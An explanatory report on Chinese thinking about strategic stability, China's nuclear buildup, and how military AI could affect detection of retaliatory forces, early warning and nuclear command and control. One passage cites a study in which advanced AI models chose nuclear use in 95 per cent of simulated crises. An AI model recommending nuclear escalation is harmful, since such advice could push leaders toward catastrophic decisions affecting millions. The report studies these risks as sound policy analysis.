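# How Chinese experts and officials see AI's effect on strategic stability and nuclear risk

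## What do Chinese experts mean by strategic stability, and why do they distrust the American version?

In nuclear strategy, strategic stability in the narrow sense means that no nuclear power has reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. Military AI could affect it because deterrence depends on how well armed forces can find an enemy's weapons, hide their own and tell a real attack from a false alarm, all of which AI could change. Chinese scholars and officials have written about this since at least 2018. Many of them use the term "strategic stability" more broadly than Americans usually do, and they commonly doubt that the United States accepts even the narrow version with China. Both the broader usage and the doubt come from an older dispute over missiles, missile defence and Taiwan.

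### The Cold War definition

The closest thing to an agreed definition of strategic stability dates from June 1990, when Washington and Moscow set out their aims for future arms talks. In the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990), the two governments agreed to seek agreements that would make weapons more likely to survive an attack, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike and set an appropriate relationship between offensive weapons and defences. They singled out missiles that carry several warheads. An attacker may destroy ten warheads by using one or two against such a missile, so the missile is a tempting target and its owner has a motive to fire it before losing it.

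Specialists distinguish crisis stability, in which neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis, from arms race stability, in which neither side would gain by building more weapons in peacetime. Both depend on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Two rivals that both have this capability are mutually vulnerable, because neither can escape destruction by attacking first. A missile shield can therefore be dangerous, since a country that expects to stop most of the retaliation has less reason not to attack. The 1990 negotiators also wanted to reduce the risk of war through accident, miscalculation, terrorism or "unexpected technological breakthrough", so even the narrow concept covered more than warhead numbers.

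### China's small force and its growth

China tested its first bomb in 1964 and has pledged ever since not to use nuclear weapons first. Officially, its forces exist only to retaliate, and for decades they were very small. Li Bin, an arms control specialist with a technical background, explains in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* that China protected this small force by keeping the number of its weapons secret, so an attacker could never be confident of having destroyed them all. When American sensors improved and this secrecy was no longer enough, China turned to mobile land-based missiles and submarines. Both approaches relied on first-strike uncertainty, the attacker's doubt that it can find and destroy every weapon.

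A hypothetical example shows how fragile this is. Suppose a country has 20 missiles, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12 per cent. If better detection raises the chance per missile to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all 20 rises to about 82 per cent. If the country has 100 missiles instead, the chance of destroying them all falls to about 37 per cent. A small force is therefore very sensitive to improvements in the enemy's sensors, and its owner can respond by hiding its missiles better or building more.

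China has been expanding its nuclear forces. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Center for Global Security Research, 2026) cites Pentagon estimates that China had 200 warheads in 2020 and 600 in 2024. The Pentagon projects 1,000 by 2030, with growth continuing until at least 2035. In 2021, outside observers discovered three fields with hundreds of new missile silos, near Yumen, Hami and Ordos. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the current stockpile at about 600 warheads, with more in production. These are all outside estimates, and Beijing publishes no figures of its own. The United States and Russia each have several thousand warheads.

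China's nuclear posture is changing along with the size of its arsenal. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report, discussed in the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, China has radars and infrared satellites that would let it launch a counterstrike before the first incoming warhead detonates. China would still be retaliating, but on the basis of a warning that could be false.

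### Two Chinese meanings

Tong Zhao, a Carnegie Endowment scholar who worked in Beijing before moving to Washington, describes in *Conventional Challenges to Strategic Stability* (2018) how the Chinese meaning of "strategic stability" narrowed. Chinese strategists traditionally used the term for the overall steadiness of a relationship between two countries, including its military, political, diplomatic and economic sides. After Western writing on deterrence reached China, experts increasingly used it for a nuclear relationship of mutual vulnerability. Zhao was writing about hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course in flight. Chinese experts feared that such accurate conventional weapons would threaten nuclear forces and blur the line between conventional and nuclear war.

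The narrow meaning is now well established among specialists. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), an American research organisation's survey of Chinese texts, found that they usually define strategic stability much as Western ones do, as the absence of incentives to escalate to nuclear war or engage in an arms race. The survey also found a distinctive label for China's relationship with the United States, "asymmetric strategic stability", in which the two sides have unequal capabilities.

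The broad meaning survived too, and Li describes two schools. The first, which he associates with Men Honghua of Tongji University, treats stability as a comprehensive condition of relations between states, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. Cai Cuihong's "complex strategic stability", a balance across many domains and actors, is closer to this school. Li belongs to the second, as do military scholars such as Lu Yin. It defines stability more narrowly, as low incentives for nuclear attack and arms racing. Li says the first school has wide influence among international relations scholars and foreign policy practitioners, while the second has less academic influence but supplies many of the participants in nuclear dialogues. An American who meets Chinese specialists at a conference may therefore hear more familiar terms than those Chinese diplomats prefer.

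The broad meaning is also official policy. In June 2016 Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement on global strategic stability in which they rejected the habit of treating it as a purely military matter of nuclear weapons. They wanted it to cover politics as well: respect for other states' interests, restraint in the use of force, no interference in internal affairs. On the military side they called on states to keep their capabilities to the minimum that security requires and objected to American missile defences in Europe and Northeast Asia. The second half of that programme is quite compatible with the 1990 text. The first half would make stability depend on how Washington behaves towards Beijing and Moscow generally. (The call for minimum capabilities has aged awkwardly, given what observers found at Yumen, Hami and Ordos five years later.)

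### The complaint about the American version

Li's school accepts the narrow definition but complains that the United States will not apply it to China. American forces track Chinese submarines in the South China Sea and the Pacific, and Washington is trying to develop satellites that could follow mobile missiles on land. Strategists call this aim damage limitation, which means destroying enough of an enemy's weapons, before or after launch, to reduce the harm they can do. Missile defence alarms Chinese experts most. Li reasons that if an American first strike destroyed most of China's arsenal, the United States would need only a small number of interceptors to stop the surviving missiles. Washington used to answer that its homeland defences were not directed at China. After the Trump administration announced the Golden Dome system, Guo Xiaobing of the China Institutes of Contemporary International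 Relations (CICIR), a state think tank, noted that the Americans had for the first time openly aimed strategic missile defence at peer or near-peer competitors.

Liu Chong, a colleague of Guo's at CICIR, took part in unofficial US-China nuclear talks in Shanghai in March 2024, the first held in person since the pandemic. He wrote about them that September in a Chinese foreign affairs magazine, and Thomas published an English translation in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*. Liu recalls that at earlier meetings, American scholars had said the United States could accept its vulnerability to China, though it would not declare so openly. This time, a well-known American whom Liu does not name said that a Chinese second strike with a few warheads was tolerable, but that one with dozens or hundreds, on the scale of the old Soviet threat, would be an intolerable "existential threat".

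Liu took this to mean that his American counterparts equated stability with the existing balance of power. He contrasts that "stable state" with a "stability logic", under which each side asks whether a change makes a first strike more or less attractive. He argues that a larger Chinese retaliatory force is stabilizing by that logic, because it reduces any American motive to pre-empt and gives China no new motive to attack the much larger American arsenal. If Washington still objects, Chinese scholars suspect that it wants to keep the option of a first strike, or at least of threatening one in a crisis.

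This is one participant's recollection of one private meeting, and an academic in Shanghai is not an authoritative source on the Pentagon's views. Still, the inference about American attitudes fits what others have written. Liu's argument holds only if the added weapons can survive an attack. Missiles in fixed silos are easier to find than missiles on trucks, though attacking several hundred silos would use up many of the attacker's warheads. Silo missiles that China intends to launch on warning also create a danger that can't be measured by counting retaliatory warheads. Liu's argument is strongest for submarines and mobile launchers and weaker for much of what China has been building.

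### Should Washington admit that it is vulnerable?

Some Americans regard China's ability to retaliate as a fact that policy cannot change, while others refuse to accept it, or at least to say that they do. Brookings' *China and nuclear weapons* identifies the main worry as the loss of some of the United States' capacity for damage limitation, meaning its ability to reduce the harm in an all-out nuclear war, as Chinese forces become more survivable. The United States can want to keep that ability without planning to start such a war or believing it would come through unscathed, but the hardware looks much the same to Beijing whatever the intention.

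Another objection rests on what strategists call the stability-instability paradox, in which two countries that dare not fight a nuclear war may feel freer to fight a conventional one. If Washington announced that it accepted vulnerability, the argument goes, Beijing might conclude that it could use force against Taiwan or press Japan with less fear of escalation. American allies have the most to lose, since they rely on a promise that the United States would run nuclear risks on their behalf. A Pacific Forum (2022) volume on the question includes chapters on Japanese, South Korean and Australian perspectives. In it, Matthew Costlow questions the assumptions behind a declaration, and Lewis Dunn considers how Washington might make one and get something in return.

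Peters (2026) goes much further in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation. He argues that mutual vulnerability no longer applies once there are three nuclear peers, because any two of them together could achieve first-strike superiority over the third. He wants the United States to abandon the principle and invest in offensive strike options and missile defence. But his reasoning applies to all three countries. China has the smallest arsenal of the three, so a Chinese planner who accepted Peters's premise would have a strong reason to keep expanding it.

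In the Pacific Forum volume, Zhao argued that Washington should discuss mutual vulnerability with China, a more modest step than declaring it. A discussion commits nobody in advance, and it would let American officials ask what restraint China might offer. But Zhao (2022) conceded that the situation had become less certain than when Beijing was mostly seeking a basic secure second-strike capability. An American acknowledgement of mutual vulnerability would have had obvious value to a government that worried only about whether its few missiles would survive. If Beijing now wants something larger from its arsenal, the same acknowledgement may achieve very little.

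### What the buildup is for

Zhao distinguishes between a narrow Chinese aim and a broad one. The narrow aim is to prevent others from attacking China with nuclear weapons or coercing it with them. The broad aim is to get the United States to adopt a more accommodating policy towards China overall. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) attributes China's nuclear expansion mainly to politics. His *Dangerous Parallax*, published by the Arms Control Association, argues that Chinese leaders came to see the United States as an existential threat during Trump's first term, more because the overall relationship collapsed than because American nuclear policy changed. It argues that they then relied on the perceived coercive power of nuclear weapons to stabilize the relationship, a mission the Chinese military calls "strategic counterbalance".

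In *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Zhao warned of the consequences of China's growing nuclear stockpile, which by American assessments had almost tripled since 2019. If Chinese leaders believe that a bigger arsenal makes Washington more careful, they have had little reason to reconsider since Trump returned to office, because American policy on Taiwan has become more cautious and the president has sought business deals.

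Others read the same buildup as ordinary military prudence. Zhang (2026) draws on Chinese sources in *China's Nuclear Buildup* to argue that the size and shape of the force have followed leaders' judgments about the main adversary since the 1960s. On this reading, the strategy has stayed the same while the adversary has changed from the Soviet Union to a far more capable United States. Li's account of sensors and interceptors is consistent with this view. Niu's Tsinghua University paper, *Nuclear Weapons and China's National Security*, also describes a consistent purpose alongside changing perceptions of threat.

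The two readings predict different limits on the buildup. A force sized against American sensors and interceptors has a rough ceiling, the point at which enough warheads would survive and get through. A force meant to make Washington respectful has no ceiling, because nobody can calculate how many warheads that would take. Beijing could help outsiders choose between the readings by explaining itself, but so far it has not. As the Arms Control Association pointed out, Beijing neither acknowledged the buildup nor gave its reasons in its arms control white paper of November 2025, the first since the silos came to light. It did accuse the United States in that paper of strengthening its war-fighting capabilities and deliberately blurring the line between missile defence and offence. On present evidence, the military explanation accounts well for the move to mobile missiles and submarines, but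 less well for the pace since 2020. Zhao's explanation accounts better for that pace, though he is inferring the motives of a very secretive leadership.

Klingensmith (2026), a former American officer in the nuclear field, argues in *Rethinking Strategic Stability with China* that China resists arms control because of a "status deficit", a gap between the rank it believes it holds and the rank others grant it. She recommends offering recognition where coercion has failed. Her idea overlaps with Zhao's broad aim, but it is hard to test because almost any Chinese behaviour can count as a search for status.

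*Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026), Zhao's latest long study for the Carnegie Endowment, compares how Beijing and Washington see each other. Beijing has concluded that Washington maintains a posture for fighting nuclear wars. Washington rejects that description. It keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first, but only in extreme circumstances, and its main nuclear aim towards China is to deter Chinese first use. It worries more about Chinese first use as China continues to expand its arsenal without explaining why. American strategists also expect that China, if it were losing a conventional war, would threaten nuclear escalation to make the United States back down. Each government therefore believes that the other might use nuclear weapons first, and regards its own preparations as a response. Zhao's proposed agenda includes America's allies as well as the two governments, which makes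 sense if the most likely war would begin over an American ally or partner.

### Politics first

Chinese officials have concluded from the broad view that China and the United States should stabilise their political relationship before they take on nuclear issues. Zhao reported in 2024 that officials were making this message increasingly clear. In July of that year Beijing suspended official arms control talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

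Beijing has several reasons for wanting to address hostility before warheads. If hostility is the real source of danger, an agreement about warheads leaves the cause in place. Washington also wants talks, so withholding them gives China a little leverage on the Taiwan issue. Finally, China has long depended on secrecy. When both sides disclose how many weapons they have and where they are, the side with fewer gives up more, because disclosure reduces an attacker's uncertainty about whether a first strike would succeed.

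Past dealings with the United States also contribute to Chinese distrust. Li recounts that China showed American nuclear scientists around its weapons laboratory and test site in the early 1990s, and that the United States then withdrew its offer of a return visit to Nevada. An exchange between the two countries' weapons laboratories collapsed after the 1999 Cox Report, in which a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing warhead designs. In 2001 the George W. Bush administration asked for strategic stability to be removed from the agenda of a long-running conference in Monterey. In 2018 the United States sanctioned the Chinese military's Equipment Development Department, which had supplied many of the people who understood the subject. Li tells this from the Chinese side and leaves out the 2024 suspension of talks, but the account shows why Chinese participants find American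 complaints about their reluctance hard to accept.

The policy has had Chinese critics. In *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear Entanglement*, Acton, Zhao and Li (2018) urged China, Russia and the United States not to wait for better political relations before trying to manage new technologies. That is the closest these works by Zhao come to AI, which is not the subject of any of them. History supports this advice. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty limiting missile defences in May 1972, less than three weeks after American aircraft mined the harbour of Haiphong, the main port of Moscow's ally North Vietnam. Liu himself cites the Cold War treaties as proof that adversaries can share an analytical framework.

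### Is the broad definition any better?

The broad definition of strategic stability is broader in two ways, which should be judged separately. The first is that it includes more causes of instability. Conventional missiles, satellites, cyberattacks and AI can all change the chances that a nuclear force survives or that a leader misreads a warning, and anyone who leaves them out will misjudge the incentives to strike first. Including them is a real improvement on counting warheads, but the narrow definition can include them all too, and Li's version already does.

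The broad definition is also less precise, because it uses "strategic stability" to mean good relations between states rather than low incentives for nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union had bad relations but, for long stretches, fairly stable deterrence. The broad definition rules out that combination, which makes it harder to see which weapons or procedures are dangerous. It also lets a government deflect any question about its own missile silos by pointing to another country's conduct.

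Chinese official practice suggests that bargaining partly explains which meaning of strategic stability Beijing uses. When Beijing criticises American missile defence, it argues quite rigorously from the narrow meaning, which concerns survivability and retaliation. When Americans ask about the size of China's arsenal, Chinese officials talk about the relationship as a whole. But the broad meaning is older than China's nuclear buildup, so nobody invented it to justify the new silos, and scholars like Men sincerely believe in it. The American definition is also a bargaining position, because it would freeze a large American advantage. Jiang (2026), a scholar at Fudan University, describes the whole Cold War nuclear order as something that two superpowers built partly to protect their own hegemony.

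Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 gave the two governments a shared phrase, "constructive strategic stability". Cronin and Tsujihiro, in *Trump-Xi Summit's Nuclear Shadow over Asia*, trace it to Chinese diplomatic formulas of the Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao years, which would put it closer to the broad meaning than to the 1990 text. Two months after the summit, the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review ran an opinion piece titled *Strategic stability needs a shared meaning* (2026).

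A fair test of the politics-first position would be whether Beijing will settle a specific nuclear danger while the wider relationship is still poor. Li points to one such danger, reporting that many Chinese scholars fear AI could make accidental escalation more likely. He sees no major obstacle to China and the United States agreeing that only humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

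## How do Chinese experts think AI could upset nuclear deterrence?

Chinese specialists worry about accidental escalation, the danger that Li Bin singles out, but they also fear that AI will help the United States find the missiles and submarines with which China would retaliate. A workshop held in Beijing on 6 and 7 September 2018 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and CICIR produced an early and detailed statement of both worries. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Saalman, 2019) collects essays by 13 experts from East Asia, Russia and the United States. Most of the essays are longer versions of workshop talks. Five of the contributors were Chinese, and Saalman, an American researcher at SIPRI, translated three of their essays.

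### Finding the missiles

Li Xiang, one of the five, expects AI to be as useful for reading satellite photographs and pictures from long-range drones as it is for recognising still images such as faces. A country with better surveillance would gradually learn how its opponent's nuclear force behaves. In China's case, Li means the rules by which mobile missiles deploy, their routes and their launch sites. If the United States knew all this, the first-strike uncertainty on which China relies would disappear, and Washington could expect to destroy the Chinese arsenal before China launched it.

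Li thinks China would have to respond by raising the alert level of its weapons, presumably so that it could launch them before losing them. American commanders would then have a stronger reason to strike early, because they would face missiles that were ready to launch. Both sides would lean towards pre-emption. This conclusion is awkward for China, which has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and Li does not say what would happen to the pledge.

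The same reasoning applies at sea. AI can help a navy collect and process a submarine's sound signature, and underwater drones can approach for a closer look. Li sees one benefit, since a navy that can recognise a missile submarine is less likely to sink one by mistake in a conventional battle. But communication under water is difficult, so the owner of an armed underwater drone might be unable to call it back. AI would also help missile defences recognise targets and calculate trajectories, so fewer of China's surviving missiles would get through.

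Li's main evidence is a 2017 University of Missouri study in which researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on 2,200 satellite images of surface-to-air missile sites. Li reports in Saalman's volume that the program took 42 minutes to find Chinese sites that a human would need nearly 60 hours to find, and that it was roughly 90 per cent accurate. It had trouble with camouflaged sites.

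Air-defence sites are much easier to find than mobile launchers. They are large, have a recognisable layout and don't move, so a week-old photograph is still useful. A launcher can hide in a tunnel or under netting. A photograph of it is out of date as soon as it drives away, and faster analysis doesn't shorten the wait for the next satellite pass.

False alarms would also make launchers harder to find. Suppose there were 100 launchers and 10,000 lorries that looked like them from above, and software classified 90% of each correctly. It would find 90 launchers but also flag 1,000 lorries, so only about one flag in 12 would be a launcher. Other sensors could rule out many of the lorries. Cai Cuihong, another contributor, worries about AI that combines data from different sensors for this kind of task, though she thinks it would be extremely difficult to build.

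### What better detection would change

If detection does improve, an attacker's chance of escaping retaliation could rise sharply, as the earlier example of a force with 100 missiles shows. If the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others, ten survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 1 in 38,000. At 99 per cent, one survives on average, and the chance that none survives is 37 per cent.

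The assumption of independence matters a great deal, because launchers in one force follow the same procedures, and an attacker that understood those procedures could find many launchers at once. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the attacker has worked out the patrol rules and destroys every launcher, and a 10 per cent chance that it hasn't and destroys none. Each launcher still faces a 90 per cent risk and ten still survive on average, but the chance that none survives is now 90 per cent. Li is therefore right to worry more about rules and routes than about single sightings. The attacker has reason to worry too, because it can't test its theory before the war and has a 10 per cent chance of facing all 100 launchers.

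China could also use AI to hide its missiles. Li recommends that the weaker nuclear power consider using it to plan missile routes around the patterns of satellite reconnaissance and to improve camouflage, deception and decoys. His argument therefore depends on the searching side improving faster than the hiding side, and the Missouri study does not show that it will.

Other Chinese writers disagree about how serious the threat is, as Alex Lewis Richter found in a 2025 survey of the debate for the Jamestown Foundation. An opinion piece in the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), warned in 2021 that swarms of drones could get through layered air defences and cripple China's ability to retaliate. A 2020 article in a Chinese international relations journal described a much smaller threat. It argued that drones with conventional explosives are poor at destroying reinforced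 silos, that missile launchers can hide in mountain caves, and that no one could deploy enough underwater drones to search a wide stretch of ocean.

Some analysts answer the last point by proposing to watch the narrow passages that submarines must use. China has six missile submarines and the United States has 14, so each one an enemy finds matters more to China. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026) cites American research that China has already placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space, with the eventual aim of tracking American submarines around the world. Li Xiang presents AI-assisted reconnaissance almost entirely as an American threat, but American planners could now make much the same argument about China.

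### Cai Cuihong's wider balance

Cai thinks that nuclear weapons protect a great power only against a large-scale attack on its core territory, and that it has many other interests to defend. Her "complex strategic stability" is therefore a balance that also includes conventional forces, cyberspace, technology and countries without nuclear weapons. She quotes the 2016 Chinese-Russian statement in support. Her essay in Saalman's volume describes five ways AI could affect this balance.

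| Cai's effect | How AI could destabilise | How AI could stabilise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empowerment of nuclear weapons | Surveillance and missile defence threaten retaliatory forces; hackers corrupt command systems | Better early warning makes a mistaken launch less likely; transparency raises mutual confidence |
| Enhancement of conventional forces | Countries without AI fall behind and turn to asymmetric warfare; terrorists obtain autonomous weapons | Each side sees the battlefield more clearly and has less motive to start a war |
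| Penetration of the whole economy and society | The leading country takes most of the gains | Other countries catch up faster than in earlier industrial revolutions |
| Behavioural risk | Conventional attacks endanger nuclear forces; leaders find force easier to use; opponents misread a drone's behaviour | Unmanned weapons lower the cost of some necessary operations |
| Psychological anxiety | Fear of falling behind makes states pursue advantage and suspect each other | None |

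Cai expects AI's impact to be negative in most cases. Her most doubtful claim is that transparency is stabilising, because it seems to contradict Li Xiang's whole argument. Whether it stabilises depends on what becomes transparent. Neither country has to act on a rumour if both can see that no attack is under way. But a country has good reason to be nervous if its rival can see where it keeps its missiles, particularly if it has relied on hiding them. Cai recognises this elsewhere in the essay, where she writes that AI-assisted targeting matters more to China and Russia because they rely on mobile missiles.

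Cai's claim about catching up has held up better. Cai observed that Britain's technological lead over China at the time of the First Opium War was decades or even centuries, while developing countries could now match a new technology within a year or two. In 2026, Yuan judged that China had yet to overtake the United States in military AI but was closing the gap rapidly. This may not reassure anyone, since a country whose lead is shrinking could feel the anxiety that Cai describes.

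### Cheaper wars and a note of doubt

Jiang Tianjiao, now at Fudan University, discussed missiles in his 2019 essay but also argued that unmanned weapons would make governments more willing to fight. Heavy losses in two world wars had made them reluctant, he wrote, but the side using unmanned weapons would risk fewer soldiers. He thought that some autonomous platforms, including underwater drones, made accidental launch and nuclear war more likely.

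Yet Jiang suspected that people were exaggerating AI's military importance. In 2019 there were many imagined uses but few real ones to study. He also thought that AI should make an army more efficient at defeating an opponent, but that deterring one depends on how its leaders make decisions. History, culture and bureaucratic quarrels influence those decisions, and Jiang doubted that AI could do much about them. This is a good objection to treating deterrence as a contest of sensors. It does not refute Li Xiang's argument, though, since a leader with all those biases can still panic about whether his missiles will survive. There are also more real cases to study now. Yuan points to the American and Israeli strikes on Iran as a recent demonstration of AI in military operations.

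Liu Yangyue, who wrote about deterring cyberattacks, was similarly undecided. Machine learning could strengthen defences and help identify attackers, but it could also let small groups carry out attacks that once required a state, which would make attackers harder to identify.

### Blaming Washington, and connecting the domains

By 2025 Jiang sounded more alarmed. In *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, Ding and Jiang (2025) accuse Washington of extending AI from conventional to nuclear weapons to preserve its military superiority and hegemony. They group the dangers by the two parts of strategic stability in its narrow sense. In a crisis, AI could provoke pre-emptive nuclear strikes. In peacetime, it could set off an arms race and make military capabilities more opaque. They recommend that China promote international rules and cooperate with the United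 States, but also improve its own ability to fight with AI. Given the article's own account of arms racing, an American could read that last recommendation as a reason for the United States to do the same.

*Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang, 2025), a policy brief for an international audience, is more even-handed. Jiang mainly discusses entanglement, meaning that space, cyber, AI and nuclear systems depend on one another, so an attack on one can damage the rest. For example, a cyberattack on a satellite or ground station might disrupt nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, networks and procedures through which a country receives warnings and orders the use of its nuclear weapons. Jiang is especially worried about Starlink, the American commercial satellite network, which he thinks the United States could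 quickly turn to military use in a crisis.

He argues that AI makes such accidents harder to interpret because an enemy could corrupt the data an analysis system relies on. He also cites a King's College London study in which advanced AI models chose nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. That finding is alarming if leaders ask such models for advice, but it is weak evidence about systems that only sort radar data.

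Jiang proposes, among other things, that China and the United States promise not to attack the AI systems in each other's NC3, and that they begin a ban on nuclear-armed unmanned vehicles by keeping them out of the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. He acknowledges that the first idea has a problem, because NC3 may include civilian and dual-use equipment that an attacker can't easily tell apart from the rest. He also reports that some Chinese experts think a no-first-use policy reduces the time pressure on NC3 and so addresses the root cause of the risk from AI.

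This argument is strong as long as the country with the policy is prepared to wait. A government that will retaliate only after a nuclear explosion doesn't need software to judge a radar signal in minutes. China's move towards launching a counterstrike before the first warhead lands would bring back the time pressure, even if the pledge didn't change.

In July 2026, it was still an open question whether shorter decision times and more visible military operations would strengthen stability or make miscalculation more likely. Cai had listed both possibilities seven years earlier. The introduction to *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, raises this question. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua recorded a discussion that July with Lu Chuanying of Tongji University and Yasmin Afina of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament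 Research.

### The case for AI inside NC3

Not all Chinese writing treats AI in nuclear systems as a threat. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023), an annotated bibliography of Chinese-language work, quotes one text that lists three ways of combining AI with nuclear weapons: analysing intelligence and assisting decisions, improving command and control, and building launchers that can operate more autonomously. These carry very different risks. Software that helps an analyst spot a missile launch leaves people time to disagree with it, at least in principle, while an autonomous launcher might not.

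Early warning produces more data than commanders can absorb in a few minutes. Some of the experts in Richter's survey for the Jamestown Foundation hope that AI could screen this data, separate real warnings from false ones and give leaders more time. A few also foresee AI suggesting possible responses. Critics reply that AI learns from examples, and that the nuclear field offers very few. There is no record of a large nuclear attack on which to train a warning system. An enemy could also feed the system misleading data, or circulate fake recordings of political and military leaders in a crisis.

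Yuan concludes that Chinese analysts still have relatively low trust in AI and see human intervention as central to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). He also finds them generally confident that overall strategic stability can be maintained, partly because nuclear powers protect their retaliatory forces by hardening, hiding and duplicating them. His account is less alarming than Li Xiang's. It fits a China with hundreds of new silos better than the China of 2018, whose deterrent Li described as a small force of mobile missiles.

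### Missed attacks and false alarms

An early-warning system can raise an alarm when there is no attack (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). In her own chapter on China, Saalman argued that American analysts worry mostly about false positives and Chinese analysts much more about false negatives, because they doubt China's early warning and fear stealthy, fast and precise American weapons. She thought this worry could push China to automate more of its command and control, and that the automation could then produce false positives. She added that Chinese technical writings contained little or nothing about requiring a person to take part in the decision (keeping a "human in the loop").

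Saalman's point about false negatives is persuasive. Adjusting a given detector to miss fewer attacks usually makes it produce more false alarms. A false alarm would have been frightening but survivable when China intended to absorb an attack before responding, but it could start a nuclear war if China may now launch on warning, so Saalman's concern has more force today than it had in 2019.

Her observation about human control is weaker evidence. She supports it by citing a conference paper on data links for drones, and an engineer writing about data links has little reason to discuss who may order a nuclear strike. Li Xiang does discuss this in the same volume. He recalls the 1983 false alarm from a Soviet satellite, which human judgement kept from becoming a catastrophe, and concludes that people must keep ultimate control of nuclear weapons even though their judgement isn't always reliable.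 So Chinese strategists were thinking about the problem, even if the engineers weren't. It would still be worrying if the people who build these systems never read the strategists.

### Whose views are these?

The contributors to the SIPRI volume wrote in their own names, with a statement that their views were not those of their institutions. Other texts come from people closer to the armed forces. Richter draws on analysts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, who wrote that AI-assisted cyberattacks could paralyse nuclear systems so quickly that leaders would feel pressure to use their weapons. Su and Yuan quote Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the science and technology commission under China's top military body, who expected AI to bring about "a profound military revolution". Liu's statement is good evidence that senior officers wanted military AI, but not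 that they planned to put AI in charge of nuclear weapons.

Some of the apparent Chinese consensus also comes from abroad. Cai relies heavily on a 2018 report by the American research organisation RAND for the forecast that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by 2040, and even for the statement that China and Russia seem to believe the United States is using AI to threaten their nuclear forces. Some experts outside China share the underlying fears. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, writing for SIPRI in 2025, also warned that AI in conventional weapons could threaten second-strike capability and that opaque advice from AI could bias leaders towards acting.

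Chinese authors write much more openly about American programmes than about China's. That may be caution, but many of them probably lack the information. Saalman's 2026 SIPRI survey, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, found that China has released only limited official information about the structure of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Jiang writes that academics still have a limited understanding of how far any country has applied AI militarily, which makes it hard to work out what meaningful human control would consist of.

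## What has Beijing said officially about military AI and strategic stability?

Official Chinese statements on military AI are much easier to find than facts about how China uses it. The basic text is the Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). Chinese diplomats submitted it in Geneva that December to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, whose members also discuss autonomous weapons. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, ambassador Li Song called the paper China's first proposal for regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the convention.

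### The 2021 position paper

China groups its requests under eight headings, beginning with strategic security. Under that heading, it calls on all countries, "especially major countries", not to seek "absolute military advantage" when they develop military AI. It also asks them to avoid strategic miscalculation, in which a government misjudges a rival's actions or intentions, and to avoid damaging "global strategic balance and stability". China doesn't define absolute military advantage, but in context it means a superiority so great that other states could no longer deter the country that held it.

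Under the heading of military policies, China accepts that countries will build advanced weapons and strengthen their "legitimate defense capabilities", but says they must never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. It also opposes using a lead in AI to undermine another country's sovereignty or territorial security. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so it would presumably apply this principle to American military support for the island but not to a Chinese operation against it. Under law and ethics, China takes the more conventional position that new weapons should comply with the laws of war and that countries should try to reduce collateral casualties.

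The most concrete request, under technological security, is that weapons must be under human control and countries must make efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. This does not require a person to approve each attack, so a drone could choose and strike its own targets and still comply if an operator could call it off. An armed underwater drone that had lost contact with its owner, one of Li Xiang's worries, would not meet the requirement.

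On research and development, China wants countries to restrain themselves, train operators and treat humans as ultimately responsible for what a weapon does. On risk management, it wants stricter rules for riskier systems and no premature use of technology that could have serious consequences. On rule-making, it calls for a universal international regime. On international cooperation, it asks developed countries to help developing ones govern AI, and objects to "overstretching the notion of national security" and to man-made barriers in science and technology.

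China does not mention nuclear weapons in the paper, partly because the forum, the CCW, covers conventional arms. China also does not explain how AI might damage strategic stability or propose any verification measures. The paper is not binding on anyone, including China.

### Superiority as the danger

The American-Soviet statement of 1990 treated an incentive to strike first as the danger to stability, so an unequal balance could still be stable if the weaker side's weapons could survive an attack. The Chinese paper describes a danger that begins when one country pulls too far ahead. This is closer to the broad Chinese idea of stability as a condition of relations between states.

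The two ideas often lead to the same conclusion. American reconnaissance good enough to find China's mobile missiles would be a form of superiority and would make a first strike more attractive. But if two equally strong countries both relied on hasty, unreliable AI to warn them of attack, the situation would be very dangerous even though neither had an absolute advantage. China deals with that case mostly outside the strategic security heading, by asking countries to keep making AI more reliable and not to use it prematurely where the consequences could be serious.

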